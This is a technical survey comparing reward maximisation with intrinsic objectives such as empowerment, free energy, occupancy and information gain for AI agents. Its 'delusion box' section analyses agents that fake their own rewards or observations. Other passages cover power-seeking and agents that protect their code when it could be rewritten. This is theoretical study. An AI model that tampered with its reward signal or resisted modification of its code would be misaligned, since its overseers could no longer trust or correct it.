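Expected free energy is also closely related to the divergence objective. When inference is exact and preferences are over observations, it equals the divergence of the observations from the target plus their ambiguity. Ambiguity cannot be negative when observations are discrete, so expected free energy is then never smaller than the divergence. Millidge and colleagues say that it is an upper bound only when information gain exceeds the entropy of the observations, but by their own equation it is one when information gain does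 not exceed that entropy, which is always true of discrete observations.

### When free energy becomes reward

Da Costa and colleagues prove that reward maximisation is a limiting case of active inference over a finite number of steps. If the agent can observe the state fully and the target comes from a reward, minimising expected free energy means maximising

$$H(Q)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_Q[R]$$

As $\lambda$ grows, the reward term outweighs the entropy. In the limit, the action sequences that minimise expected free energy are among those with the highest expected reward. If several tie, the agent chooses the one whose future states have the highest entropy. In a partially observable environment, it chooses the one with the highest value of this entropy minus the ambiguity, provided its inference is exact.

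For example, suppose one action always leads to a state with a reward of 1, and another leads to one of four equally likely states, each with a reward of 0.8. The second action has two bits of entropy but 0.2 less reward, so the agent prefers it when $\lambda$ is below 10 and prefers the first when $\lambda$ is above 10. A finite $\lambda$ can therefore be enough in a particular environment, but no single finite value works for all environments.

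The result also depends on how the agent plans. A common version of active inference scores whole action sequences in advance and favours actions that begin sequences with low expected free energy. Da Costa and colleagues show that this version is guaranteed to maximise reward only when there is one step left. Suppose an agent can go left or right and must then press one of two buttons. Going left leads at random to one of two places, and a different button gives a reward of 1 in each. Going right gives 0.6 whichever button the agent presses. If the agent chooses the button in advance, it expects only 0.5 from going left, so it goes right. But it could get 1 by going left and choosing the button after seeing where it is. A more sophisticated version of active inference plans backwards from the last step and considers only the future actions it would choose. In the limit, this version reproduces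 the standard method for finding the best policy over any finite number of steps.

The proof therefore makes reward maximisation a special case of active inference. Where the two agree, variety and ambiguity only break ties. Da Costa and colleagues recommend finite values of $\lambda$ for environments the agent still has to learn. They leave open how the resulting exploration relates to Bayes-adaptive planning, in which a reward maximiser already seeks useful information.

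Free energy also becomes reward in a fully observed, deterministic environment. Each action sequence there leads to only one sequence of states, so $H(Q)$ is zero for every action sequence. An agent that compares action sequences by expected free energy then ranks them by reward for any positive $\lambda$. In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (2024), Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues proved a related result for an infinite number of steps with discounting. In a deterministic environment, their free-energy agent is equivalent to one that receives a reward of 1 for each step it is alive and 0 once it is dead. They also proved that the best free-energy policy is deterministic in general. The entropy in expected free energy comes from the environment's randomness, so the agent gains nothing by choosing its actions at random.

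### Does a perfect reward maximiser maximise empowerment?

The strongest claim that the two objectives are one concerns AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a reward-maximising agent. AIXI considers every computable environment, weighs each by how well it fits the agent's experience, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. It would need unlimited computation. A variant called Self-AIXI learns to predict its own actions with a weighted mixture of policies, $\zeta$, instead of searching all possible futures. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) argues that AIXI also maximises empowerment.

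Their argument begins with the usual way to estimate empowerment. A program guesses the action $A$ from the outcome $S'$. If $p(a\mid s')$ is the true probability of the action given the outcome and $q(a\mid s')$ is the program's guess, the estimate is

$$\mathcal{E}_q=I(A;S')-\mathbb{E}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}[p(a\mid s')\,\|\,q(a\mid s')]$$

The divergence is never negative, so the estimate is a lower bound on the mutual information. Hayashi and Takahashi replace the true probability with the optimal policy $\pi^*$ and the guess with Self-AIXI's mixture $\zeta$. The gap then becomes $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\zeta)$, which measures how far Self-AIXI is from the optimal policy. They argue that this divergence goes to zero as Self-AIXI learns, and describe this as equivalent to maximising variational empowerment.

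But a divergence of zero only makes the estimate accurate. If an agent always turns the lamp on, a program can guess its action perfectly, so the divergence is zero, but the estimate is also zero because the action carries no information. If the agent instead tosses a fair coin to decide, and the program gives the correct action a probability of 0.9, the divergence is 0.152 bits and the estimate is 0.848 bits. The estimate is larger even though the guess is worse, because the action now carries one bit of information.

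The mutual information in the argument could also mean the state's full empowerment, the maximum over all ways of choosing actions. It would then be one bit for the lamp whatever the agent does, and estimating it more accurately would not lead the agent to states with higher empowerment. The divergence from AIXI's policy would also be the wrong gap, because the policy that earns the most reward may not be the one that maximises the mutual information.

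AIXI's own policy makes the problem worse because it always takes the action with the highest expected reward. Unless there is a tie, the history determines its next action, and an action that is certain has no mutual information with its outcome. Hayashi and Takahashi sometimes replace this rule with a softmax, which also gives some probability to actions with lower expected reward. Such a policy can create mutual information, but it is no longer AIXI's. They justify the change by noting that both rules have the same most probable action, but mutual information depends on the probabilities of all the actions.

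Replacing $p(a\mid s')$ with the policy is also invalid in general. A policy gives the probability of an action before its outcome is known, while $p(a\mid s')$ gives its probability afterwards. If the agent sets the lamp by a coin toss, the probability that it chose "on" is one half beforehand and 1 once the lamp is lit. Treating these as equal removes the information that empowerment measures. For a single action, the mutual information becomes zero by assumption, leaving only $-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\zeta)$. This term reaches its maximum of zero when Self-AIXI has learned the optimal policy, but it measures how closely $\zeta$ imitates $\pi^*$, not how much control the agent has.

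Over several steps, some information can remain after this replacement, because later actions may depend on what the agent has observed in the meantime. But this remaining information measures how much the world influences the agent's actions, whereas empowerment measures influence in the other direction.

The proof has further gaps. It relies on an earlier result that Self-AIXI's expected return approaches the optimal one, but this does not imply that its policy approaches $\pi^*$. If two doors lead to the same reward, $\pi^*$ might always use the left one while Self-AIXI settles on the right, so their returns would be equal even though their policies differed.

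Hayashi and Takahashi also connect their estimate to free energy, by approximating the divergence between two joint distributions of actions and outcomes. When a coin toss sets the lamp and the agent's model is perfect, the true divergence is zero, but the approximation gives −1 bit, even though a KL divergence cannot be negative. This one-bit error is the bit that they then identify as empowerment.

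The general conclusion also fails in a simple environment. Suppose an agent can move permanently into either of two rooms. One is sealed, has no controls and gives a reward of 1 per step. The other is full of switches and gives 0.9 per step. A reward maximiser that knows this chooses the sealed room, where its empowerment is zero.

Hayashi and Takahashi argue that power-seeking, the tendency of an agent to gain control over its surroundings, can come from a drive for empowerment as well as from the pursuit of reward. They describe an agent that prefers a region with many possible actions to one with few, even if both give the same short-term reward. This is plausible for an agent that has been given such a drive, but it does not show that AIXI has one. The theorems of Turner and colleagues offer a better reason to expect reward maximisers to keep their options open, but in them this behaviour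 is instrumental and depends on the reward.

### Variety as the goal and reward as the means

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues reverse the usual reduction. Under their maximum occupancy principle, varied future paths are the goal, and food matters only because an agent that starves can no longer move. Their agent maximises

$$V_\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\big[\alpha H(A\mid s_t)+\beta H(S'\mid s_t,a_t)\big]$$

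The first entropy measures the variety of the agent's choices, and the second measures the unpredictability of their results. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the importance of each. A dead agent has only one "action", staying dead, so its value is zero.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that, up to a constant factor, entropy is the only measure of occupancy that gives more credit for rarer paths, changes smoothly with their probabilities and adds up over successive steps. The proof justifies using entropy to measure occupancy, but it does not show that animals want to maximise occupancy.

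The best policy chooses actions with probability

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)\propto \exp\!\Big[\tfrac{\beta}{\alpha}H(S'\mid s,a)+\tfrac{\gamma}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\,V^*(s')\Big]$$

so it favours actions that lead to states with more varied futures. The researchers simulated such agents in several environments:

- In a grid of four rooms with food in the corners, the agent stored energy and travelled through all four rooms. When it was short of energy, it went to the food with little or no variation. An agent rewarded for food spent most of its time near one source, although the researchers had added enough random actions for it to survive as long as the first agent.
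- A simulated mouse teased a cat and led it around an obstacle, which left the food unguarded. It went clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often. A mouse rewarded for staying alive made up to 90 percent of its circuits clockwise.
- A cart with a pole swung the pole from side to side without letting it fall past 36 degrees. A cart rewarded for staying within the limits kept the pole nearly upright.
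- A four-legged robot, trained with no external reward, learned to walk, jump and spin.

In another experiment, the agent could use a lever to open a fence that confined a randomly moving pet. The pet's location was part of the state. With $\beta=0$, the agent left the fence open about half the time, because using the lever added variety to its actions. With $\beta=1$, it left the fence open almost all the time, because the pet's movements then added to the total.

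These simulations show that an agent can look purposeful without a reward for reaching any particular goal. But they are weaker evidence against reward maximisation, because the comparison agents had very simple rewards. A reward of 1 for being alive does not favour one safe behaviour over another, so the algorithm determines which of several equally safe routes the agent takes. The researchers also built variety into only the first agent's objective, so its more varied behaviour is to be expected.

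The principle's "survival instinct" is also limited. Suppose an agent has only two actions, one that keeps it in the same state and one that kills it. With $\gamma=0.9$, $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$, the best policy chooses the deadly action about 17 percent of the time, so the agent survives for about six steps on average. With $\gamma=0.99$, it still chooses that action about 3 percent of the time. An agent rewarded for being alive would never choose it, but the formula gives every available action some probability, because a sufficiently rare choice always adds more variety than it removes.

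In *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior*, Moreno-Bote, Haefner and colleagues (2026) argue that an infinite penalty for dying would make an agent keep as far from danger as possible and behave deterministically, whereas maximising occupancy gives "maximal safe path diversity". But in a deterministic environment, all policies that never lead to death avoid the penalty, including varied ones, so the penalty does not favour any of them over the others. The safe diversity they describe also requires ruling out deadly actions in advance, because the occupancy objective alone does not rule them out.

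They also object that explaining behaviour by several rewards leads to a regress, because something must decide which reward matters at a given time. A single permanent objective avoids this, and hunger and thirst can then be temporary means to it. But any single objective would stop the regress. They mention survival as an alternative, and a fixed reward for being alive could express that objective.

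### Are the other information objectives forms of occupancy?

Moreno-Bote and colleagues present several theories of intrinsic motivation as variations on the same sum of entropies. To approximate empowerment, they make the weight on unpredictable results negative, so that the agent values varied actions with predictable effects. This does not measure control. For example, an agent might toss a coin to set a lamp's switch after someone has cut the wire. Its actions have one bit of entropy, and the result is perfectly predictable because the lamp stays dark. The approximation therefore gives the agent one bit, although its empowerment is zero.

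For information gain, they treat the agent's belief as the state and give a large weight to unpredictable changes in it. This correctly gives STATIC no credit for its unpredictable results, since watching it leaves the belief unchanged. But it gives LOOK too much credit. The first LOOK moves the belief to 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability, which is one bit of unpredictability but only 0.531 bits of information. Even when the agent is almost certain of the hidden bit, each further LOOK still has about 0.469 bits of unpredictability, because one reading in ten is wrong. The total credit therefore grows without limit as the agent keeps looking, although there was only one bit to learn.

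They prefer entropy partly because the entropy of a path adds up from step to step, while the mutual information between a path of actions and a path of states generally does not. This distinguishes occupancy from some versions of empowerment, but not from information gain about a fixed unknown, which also adds up exactly once the agent's belief is part of the state.

### Finding a reward inside occupancy

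Moreno-Bote and colleagues define an extrinsic reward as one that depends on the state and action but not on the policy, and they assume that such a reward cannot model an intrinsic motivation. Their definition does not support this assumption. The empowerment of a state, in its usual form, and the unpredictability of an action's results do not depend on the policy, so both would count as extrinsic. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues had used a stricter definition, under which an extrinsic reward must also be independent of the environment's transition probabilities.

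Action entropy does depend on the policy, but it contains a fixed reward as well. If $|\mathcal{A}(s)|$ is the number of actions available in state $s$, and $u$ is the policy that chooses among them with equal probability, then

$$H(A\mid s)=\log_2|\mathcal{A}(s)|-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,u)$$

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues use this relation to show why maximising only the second term would give the agent no preference for states with many actions. The relation also shows how much of their objective is an ordinary reward. In the four-room world, the agent in effect receives $\log_2 9\approx3.17$ bits for each step with nine available actions, fewer where walls block some, and none when it is dead. It also incurs a penalty for departing from purely random choice. If $\beta$ is positive, the unpredictability of results adds another fixed reward. The penalty is therefore the only difference between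 the occupancy maximiser and an agent given these rewards externally.

That difference prevents a full reduction. As with on-policy empowerment, no fixed reward on states and actions makes choosing at random better than always taking the same action, unless we treat the choice of probabilities as the action.

A designer can also write a reward into the occupancy objective by changing the environment. Replacing a button with four identical copies adds two bits of possible variety to pressing it, which has the same effect as a two-bit reward. If the objective also counts outcomes, the designer could attach a random number generator to the desired action. Moreno-Bote and colleagues recognise the danger in their "grand roulette" paradox, in which a gambler never leaves a wheel that offers a huge number of possible bets. So what the agent values depends on how we count its actions and outcomes.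 In an environment that nobody has altered this way, there is no reason to expect the objective to match a chosen reward.

### Variety at a price

Entropy maximisation under a constraint connects the target distributions with the occupancy principle. Suppose an agent wants as much variety as possible but must collect a minimum average reward. For a single free choice among outcomes, the solution is to maximise

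$$H(Q)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_Q[R]$$

where $\lambda$ is the price of the constraint, meaning how many bits of variety the agent must give up for a small increase in the required reward, per unit of reward. The best distribution is again the target $C(s)$, which is proportional to $2^{\lambda R(s)}$.

The table gives the solution for the two freely connected rooms, where only A gives a reward of 1.

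| Minimum average reward | Share of time in A | Entropy (bits) | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.918 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.722 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | no finite value |

Maximising reward with a minimum level of variety gives the same solutions. A reward-maximising agent required to keep at least 0.722 bits of entropy would also spend 80 percent of its time in A. From this behaviour alone, we can't tell whether variety was the goal and reward the constraint, or the reverse. But if the constraint were removed, an agent maximising variety would divide its time equally, while one maximising reward would stay in A.

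## Does an agent rewarded for information end up well informed?

A designer who rewards an agent for information usually wants it to end up knowing a lot. But the agent can maximise the reward and still learn little, because many exploration rewards can also be earned through noise or control. Rewards for changes in belief are more reliable, though some are larger for learning three facts one at a time than for learning four at once.

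### Knowledge-seeking agents

AIXI, the ideal reward maximiser, needs someone to define its rewards. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) argues that AIXI is therefore not fully autonomous, and proposes an agent whose only goal is to explore its world.

This agent gives a prior weight to every program that might be producing its observations. It assumes the programs are deterministic, so each one predicts a single observation after any given history and is ruled out if that prediction is wrong. The agent tries to minimise the total weight of the programs that remain at some future step, so it chooses actions for which the remaining programs predict different observations. Orseau proves that, for certain planning horizons, the agent's performance converges to the best possible in its environment.

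In a deterministic world, surprise and information are the same. An observation with a probability of one quarter carries two bits of surprise. It also rules out hypotheses that held three quarters of the agent's belief, so the new belief diverges from the old by two bits.

In a noisy world, surprise also includes the noise, which adds 0.469 bits for every LOOK at the hidden bit and 1 bit for every toss on STATIC.

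| Action | Expected surprise (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| First LOOK | 1 | 0.531 |
| Second LOOK | 0.680 | 0.211 |
| Third LOOK | 0.589 | 0.120 |
| STATIC, at any time | 1 | 0 |

An agent rewarded for surprise is indifferent between the first LOOK and STATIC, and after one LOOK it watches STATIC forever. The 2011 agent has the same weakness. Each toss halves the probability of the agent's history, so after 20 tosses that history has a probability of about one in a million, but the agent has learned nothing about the bit.

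In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) replaced this objective with information gain. Their agent, KL-KSA, allows for programs that produce random observations. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) describes such agents as valuing a planned sequence of actions by the total information gain they expect from it. STATIC adds nothing to this total, so KL-KSA does not treat noise as information.

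Orseau and colleagues also prove that KL-KSA learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take. Intuitively, an agent with finite uncertainty has only a finite amount to learn, and it will carry out any untried plan from which it expects to gain a worthwhile amount of information. Once no such plan remains, the environments it still considers likely must produce the same results under each plan.

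Their third result is that KL-KSA avoids actions leading to inescapable traps. An agent built only to predict well might enter a trap on purpose, because its observations there would never change. KL-KSA assigns no value to such a trap because it would learn nothing there.

However, the agent can avoid only the traps it recognises. Suppose it does not discount the future and has 3 bits left to learn where it is. A door leads with equal probability to a library containing 10 bits or to an empty room with no exit. The agent will learn the 3 bits first and then open the door, because it can learn nothing more by staying. Half the time, it will be trapped in the empty room permanently.

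Reward maximisers face a similar danger if they explore thoroughly. In *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) prove that, under an assumption about the true environment, an agent guaranteed to approach optimal performance in every computable environment almost surely ends up destroyed or incapacitated. They propose instead an agent that aims only to match a mentor's performance.

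### The delusion box

An agent might also get its reward by interfering with its own senses. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) models this with a "delusion box" between the agent and the rest of the world. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program for the box. The program receives the true observation and outputs what the agent sees. Ring and Orseau ask which of four agents would use the box.

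- **The reward-seeking agent** reads its reward from its observations, so it programs the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. If it would otherwise average 0.5, it does this by the time it is two thirds sure that the box exists.
- **The goal-seeking agent** has a goal defined by what it observes, and it wants to reach that goal quickly. It has the box show the shortest sequence of observations that satisfies the goal, provided this is quicker than achieving it in the world.
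- **The prediction-seeking agent** receives 1 for each correct prediction, so it makes the box show something easy to predict.
- **The knowledge-seeking agent** gains nothing from observations it has written itself, because it already knows what they will be. While the box hides the world, the agent can't rule out any more possibilities, so it will not use the box consistently.

The reward-seeking agent needs to overwrite only its reward, so it can still observe everything else. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents replace their observations and therefore stop seeing the real environment. Ring and Orseau argue for these conclusions but don't prove them, and their argument about the knowledge-seeking agent concerns a version that already knows which environment it is in. They expect a version that has to learn its environment to behave similarly.

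They then let the environment rewrite the agent's code. In a simple version of this setting, a reward-seeking agent with a delusion box behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive, since it gets the maximum reward for as long as its code stays intact. A knowledge-seeking agent must protect its code too, but it also has to keep finding something new.

### Can an agent fake knowledge?

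In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, an interview with Luke Muehlhauser, Orseau claims that an agent can fake rewards but not knowledge, because it already knows any information it could put into the environment. He adds, with some hesitation, that knowledge-seeking may be the only non-trivial goal with this property.

For KL-KSA, the first claim follows from the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem. If an agent passes an observation through a rule it knows, the result cannot contain more information about the world than the original observation. A LOOK reading provides 0.531 bits, and a box that reverses every reading leaves that amount unchanged. A box that reverses one reading in ten at random reduces it to 0.320 bits, and a box that always shows 1 reduces it to zero.

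The claim does not hold for the 2011 agent. Orseau concedes in the interview that the agent might stare at a detuned television forever, and that one could call this "self-delusion".

Even KL-KSA is safe only if it remembers what it has learned and knows how its observations arise. Suppose it had an ERASE action that reset its belief about the hidden bit to even odds. It could then alternate LOOK and ERASE, collecting 0.531 bits from every LOOK without ever knowing more than it could learn from one reading. If its reward were the drop in entropy, each ERASE would cancel the gain from the previous LOOK. But if its reward were the KL divergence of the new belief from the old, each ERASE would add another 0.737 bits. Orseau and Ring have studied agents whose memory the environment can alter, and Orseau says that such agents would generally find it hard to notice the changes. A wrong model causes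 a similar problem, for example when an agent counts a gain of 0.531 bits from a broken LOOK.

Knowledge is probably not the only goal with this protection. Ring and Orseau define the other agents' success by what they observe. Suppose instead that an agent wants a lamp to be on, and judges this by its own belief about the lamp. If it makes the box show a lit lamp, it gains nothing, because it knows the picture is forged and its belief doesn't change. Like KL-KSA, this agent is safe because it computes its utility from a belief that takes the box into account. An external reward can therefore resist faking, provided the agent evaluates it in its model of the world rather than reading it from a sensor.

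### Knowledge-seekers in a maze

*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) compared approximations of these agents in a maze of 10 by 10 tiles. The agent could sense only whether each neighbouring tile was a wall. One tile held a dispenser that gave a reward 75 percent of the time. The agents planned six steps ahead by simulating possible futures. The results are averages over 50 runs.

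The agents had one of two models. In the first, the agent knew the whole maze except for the dispenser's location. Once it had found the dispenser, nothing remained to learn, but the payouts were still random. The two surprise-seeking agents stayed there to watch the payouts. KL-KSA had no reason to prefer any action, so it wandered at random and explored slightly more of the maze. All three agents already knew everything their model allowed them to learn, so this small advantage did not reflect greater knowledge.

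In the second model, where the agent was uncertain about every tile, KL-KSA explored considerably more than the others. In one run, it found the dispenser early, ignored it, and had discovered over 90 percent of the maze by step 440. An approximation of AIXI, by contrast, effectively stopped exploring after about 150 steps with either model. How much KL-KSA explores depends on both its reward and what its model leaves uncertain.

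### Comparing policies by their evidence

The theorem about untaken actions covers only what the agent can still do. An agent that missed a one-time chance to learn something may perfectly predict the outcome of every remaining action and still not know what it missed. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, therefore compare whole policies from the agent's first action onward.

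They ask whether the record that one policy collects could replace the record that another would have collected. A "world" is one possible way for the environment to respond to actions, and the agent doesn't know which world it is in. A decoder takes the first policy's history and turns it into an imitation of the second's, using random numbers if necessary. The decoder isn't told which world is the real one and must work in all of them. Its error is

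$$\delta=\inf_G\,\sup_Q\; d_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(G\,K_{\pi,t}(Q),\,K_{\rho,n}(Q)\big)$$

Here $K_{\pi,t}(Q)$ is the distribution of $t$-step histories that policy $\pi$ produces in world $Q$, and $G$ is the decoder. The distance $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The formula gives the best decoder's error in the worst world.

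Policy $\pi$ is at least as informative as $\rho$ if, for every length $n$, the error can be made arbitrarily small by running $\pi$ for long enough. If $\rho$ is not also at least as informative as $\pi$, then $\pi$ strictly dominates $\rho$. This comparison penalises a policy for missing an opportunity but not for taking longer.

In the room with the hidden bit, someone with a LOOK reading can imitate a STATIC toss by tossing a coin. But STATIC looks the same whether the bit is 0 or 1, so a decoder that uses it to imitate a LOOK reading can do no better than to say 1 half the time. The true frequency of 1 is 0.9 for one value of the bit and 0.1 for the other, so the error is 0.4 in either case, however long the agent watches.

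If a decision has payoffs between 0 and 1, making it with the imitation instead of the real record lowers the expected payoff by at most the size of the error.

### The alarm

Viteri and colleagues test several rewards on a machine with an alarm that will either ring once, after an unknown delay, or never ring. At the start, the agent must choose permanently between two modes. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then leaves the display blank. Play does not reveal this, but the display keeps showing a random colour and a digit the agent controls. The agent can hear the alarm in either mode.

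An agent that inspects has enough information to imitate one that plays. The display follows the same known rule in every world, so a decoder can generate its digits and colours and copy the alarm record. But an agent that plays can't work out the answer that inspection would give, because silence of any length is consistent with both a later alarm and no alarm at all. A decoder using only what that agent has seen therefore has an error of one half.

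They then work out the best policies for each reward exactly, so the failures below come from the rewards, not from difficulty in learning.

A count-based reward is larger for observations the agent has seen less often. An agent that inspects sees almost only zeros, so it earns at most about 65 over 1,000 steps. An agent that plays sees a variety of digits and colours and can earn at least 85 in the same time. For runs of 64 steps or more, every optimal policy skips the inspection.

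A surprise reward gives two bits for the first observation in either mode. In inspection, one bit is the answer and the other is a random colour, while in play both are noise. After that, the active display gives one bit each time it changes, and the blank one gives none. So the best policies always play, for any discount factor below 1. Rewarding empowerment has the same result, because only an active display responds to the agent's actions.

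The paper uses smaller environments for three other objectives. In each environment, only one of the possible first actions reveals an unknown bit.

Under the maximum occupancy principle, the agent's score is the variety of its choice plus the variety of the results. Within each world, the revealing action has a predictable result, while the alternative leads to one of two states at random. If the agent reveals the bit with probability $p$, the two terms are $H(p)$ and $1-p$ bits, so its score is $H(p)+(1-p)$, which is highest at $p=1/3$.

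An agent that maximises state-visitation entropy does worse. Testing reveals the bit but leads to one particular state in each world, whereas a random move can lead to either state, so the agent always moves at random and never learns the bit. A DIAYN-type skill-learning agent must make its two skills lead to different states, so at most one of them can include testing.

| Objective | Environment | Chance that an optimal policy makes the revealing observation | Error |
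|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely seen observations | Alarm, at least 64 steps | 0 | 1/2 |
| Surprise | Alarm, discounted | 0 | 1/2 |
| Empowerment | Alarm, discounted or long-run average | 0 | 1/2 |
| Maximum occupancy | Five states | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| State-visitation entropy | Three states | 0 | 1/2 |
| Distinct skills | Five states | 0 to 1/2 | 1/4 to 1/2 |

These agents do what they are rewarded for. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, for example, never claimed that maximising occupancy would produce knowledge. But the results are a reason not to use such a reward in place of a goal of learning about the world.

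Compression progress, Schmidhuber's curiosity reward, has a different problem, which is that an agent can maximise it without learning a fact it could have learned. Suppose one of two buttons reports an unknown fact about the world, the other reports a coin toss, and every later observation repeats the first. The fact is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the two buttons produce equally varied records. If the compressor has no information about the wiring, swapping what the buttons report doesn't change the expected reward for pressing either one. A policy that is optimal because it presses the button for the fact therefore stays optimal after the swap, when that button reports only the coin toss. Viteri and colleagues prove that, for at least one wiring, an agent following some optimal policy never learns the fact. They do not show that every optimal policy fails, and the proof doesn't apply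 if the compressor has information about which button reports the fact.

### When small steps pay more

Rewards for changes in belief all favour inspection on the alarm, as long as the agent discounts the future. But they can assign different values to the same change. If $q$ is the old belief and $p$ the new one, four possible rewards are the KL divergence, the Brier reward $\sum(p-q)^2$, the Hellinger reward $\sum(\sqrt p-\sqrt q)^2$ and the absolute reward $\sum|p-q|$. Orseau and colleagues proposed the last two for knowledge-seeking agents, and Lee and colleagues' simulated agent crashed into doors because of a bonus of the absolute kind.

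Suppose there are four hidden bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, which gives 16 possible worlds. The agent can choose FULL, which reveals all four bits at once, or PARTIAL, which reveals three of them one at a time and never reveals the fourth. The table gives the total undiscounted rewards.

| Reward | FULL | PARTIAL |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain (bits) | 4 | 3 |
| Brier | 0.938 | 0.438 |
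| Hellinger | 1.5 | 1.757 |
| Absolute | 1.875 | 3 |

An agent with the Hellinger or absolute reward chooses PARTIAL, although FULL would give it all the same information and one bit more. Under the absolute reward, each halving of the possibilities is worth 1, whether it reduces 16 worlds to eight or four to two, but going from 16 worlds to one in a single step is worth only 1.875. The total reward is the sum of the sizes of the agent's changes in belief, and several smaller changes can add up to more than one large change.

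Information gain and the Brier reward avoid this because their expected totals telescope, so the totals depend only on the first and last beliefs. In this example, FULL scores higher under both, with or without discounting.

Discounting can still lead an agent that maximises information gain to learn less than it could. Suppose one door reveals a bit immediately, and another reveals the same bit and a second one, both after seven steps. The agent can open only one door. At $\gamma=0.9$, the delayed door is worth $2\times0.9^7\approx0.957$ bits and the immediate door is worth 1 bit, so the agent chooses the immediate door and never learns the second bit.

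### When the total is a reliable guide

Without discounting, information gain is a reliable guide if there are finitely many worlds and the agent gives each a positive probability. Under these conditions, Viteri and colleagues prove that a policy which strictly dominates another has a higher total information gain. If any policies are at least as informative as every other policy, they are exactly the ones with the highest total.

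The theorem covers any reward that equals the expected increase in a continuous, strictly convex function of the belief, meaning a convex function whose graph has no straight sections. Negative entropy is such a function, but the expected payment for naming the hidden bit correctly is not, because its graph is a V with straight arms.

Total information gain, its equivalent external reward (the logarithmic score of a final forecast) and the designer's goal of a well-informed agent all agree if the unknown is fixed and the agent can collect all the available evidence in a fixed number of steps. A reduction that holds by definition does not guarantee this agreement, because a designer can call any of the rewards in the alarm example an "exploration bonus".

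With infinitely many worlds, the agreement can fail. Viteri and colleagues give the alarm a probability of 1/2 of never ringing, 1/4 of ringing at the first opportunity, 1/8 at the second, and so on. The agent starts with 2 bits of uncertainty, and every policy eventually gains all of them on average, whether or not it inspects. After ten silent opportunities, an agent that skipped the inspection puts the probability of a future alarm at about one in a thousand. Maximising the undiscounted total therefore gives the agent no reason to inspect, although any discount would.

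Whether this agent is badly informed depends on the standard. By its own prior, it will almost certainly reach the right conclusion. But Viteri and colleagues require a decoder to work in every possible world, and for any waiting time, the alarm comes later in some world. They also define a version of the comparison that averages the error over the prior, and by that measure all policies for the alarm are eventually equivalent. The alarm results for counts, surprise and empowerment therefore also depend on the stricter standard.

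But surprise and empowerment can fail without it. If an agent must choose permanently between LOOK, STATIC and the LAMP, a surprise reward makes it choose STATIC and an empowerment reward makes it choose the LAMP. Either choice leaves the agent's uncertainty about the hidden bit at one bit forever, even though there are only two worlds.

Sometimes no policy can learn everything. Suppose an agent may read only one of two hidden bits. If it reads the first with probability $s$, its error is $(1-s)/2$ for the first bit and $s/2$ for the second. No choice of $s$ dominates another, and every choice gains one bit of information. Information gain doesn't determine which hidden bit is worth knowing, so the designer must decide.

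### A direct score and its limits

Viteri and colleagues also construct a score that rises with every strict improvement, even with infinitely many worlds. They list target records that policies could have produced, measure how badly a given policy's record imitates each, and subtract a weighted average of these errors from 1. The score depends on the policy as a whole, unlike a return, which sums rewards for single steps.

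No algorithm can compute a score of this kind for every policy. Consider a policy that runs a program in the background and reveals a hidden bit only if the program stops. Delay doesn't lower the score, so if the program stops, the policy scores the same as one that reveals the bit immediately, and otherwise it scores the same as one that never reveals it. Computing the score would therefore solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

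The imitation errors can be computed for short runs. The paper compares six ways of choosing a policy in 22 sets of four or eight worlds, with two actions and two observations. One method minimises the mean error in imitating other three-step policies, and another minimises the largest error. Three others maximise information gain, the Brier reward and a count bonus respectively, and the sixth chooses actions at random. All the policies come from exact planning, with no learning from samples.

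With three steps of experience, the policy that minimised the mean error imitated the hardest four-step target better than the Brier policy did in 18 of the 22 sets, and worse in two. In a second test, with longer runs, the researchers kept the six original three-step policies as targets and counted the sets in which a new policy could imitate all six with an error of at most 0.02.

| Policy chosen for | Three steps | Four steps | Five steps |
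|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| Brier reward | 1 | 6 | 10 |
| Count bonus | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Random actions | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Smallest mean error | 1 | 4 | 14 |
| Smallest maximum error | 1 | 4 | 16 |

The direct scores were ahead only at five steps. This is weak evidence that they are better in general, because the researchers designed the comparisons after inspecting the cases. In an earlier test on ten sets of worlds, which used a different measure of success, a direct score never beat the Brier reward and lost to it five times.

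The study also found that policies with almost the same information reward can collect different evidence. In one set of worlds, the agent's first action commits it to repeated noisy readings of one of two bits. One information-maximising policy always read the same bit, and it had an error of 0.236 when imitating a policy that chose between the bits almost evenly. Switching to a nearly even choice removed this error without measurably changing the information reward.

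## Can behaviour show which of the two is being maximised?

The same behaviour fits many different rewards, so behaviour alone can't show what an agent is maximising. But it can rule out a particular kind of reward if we specify that kind in advance. In experiments with animals and people, this is usually an external reward such as juice, food or money. The experimenter offers information that can't increase that reward and sees whether the subject still seeks the information.

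### Why a policy does not reveal its reward

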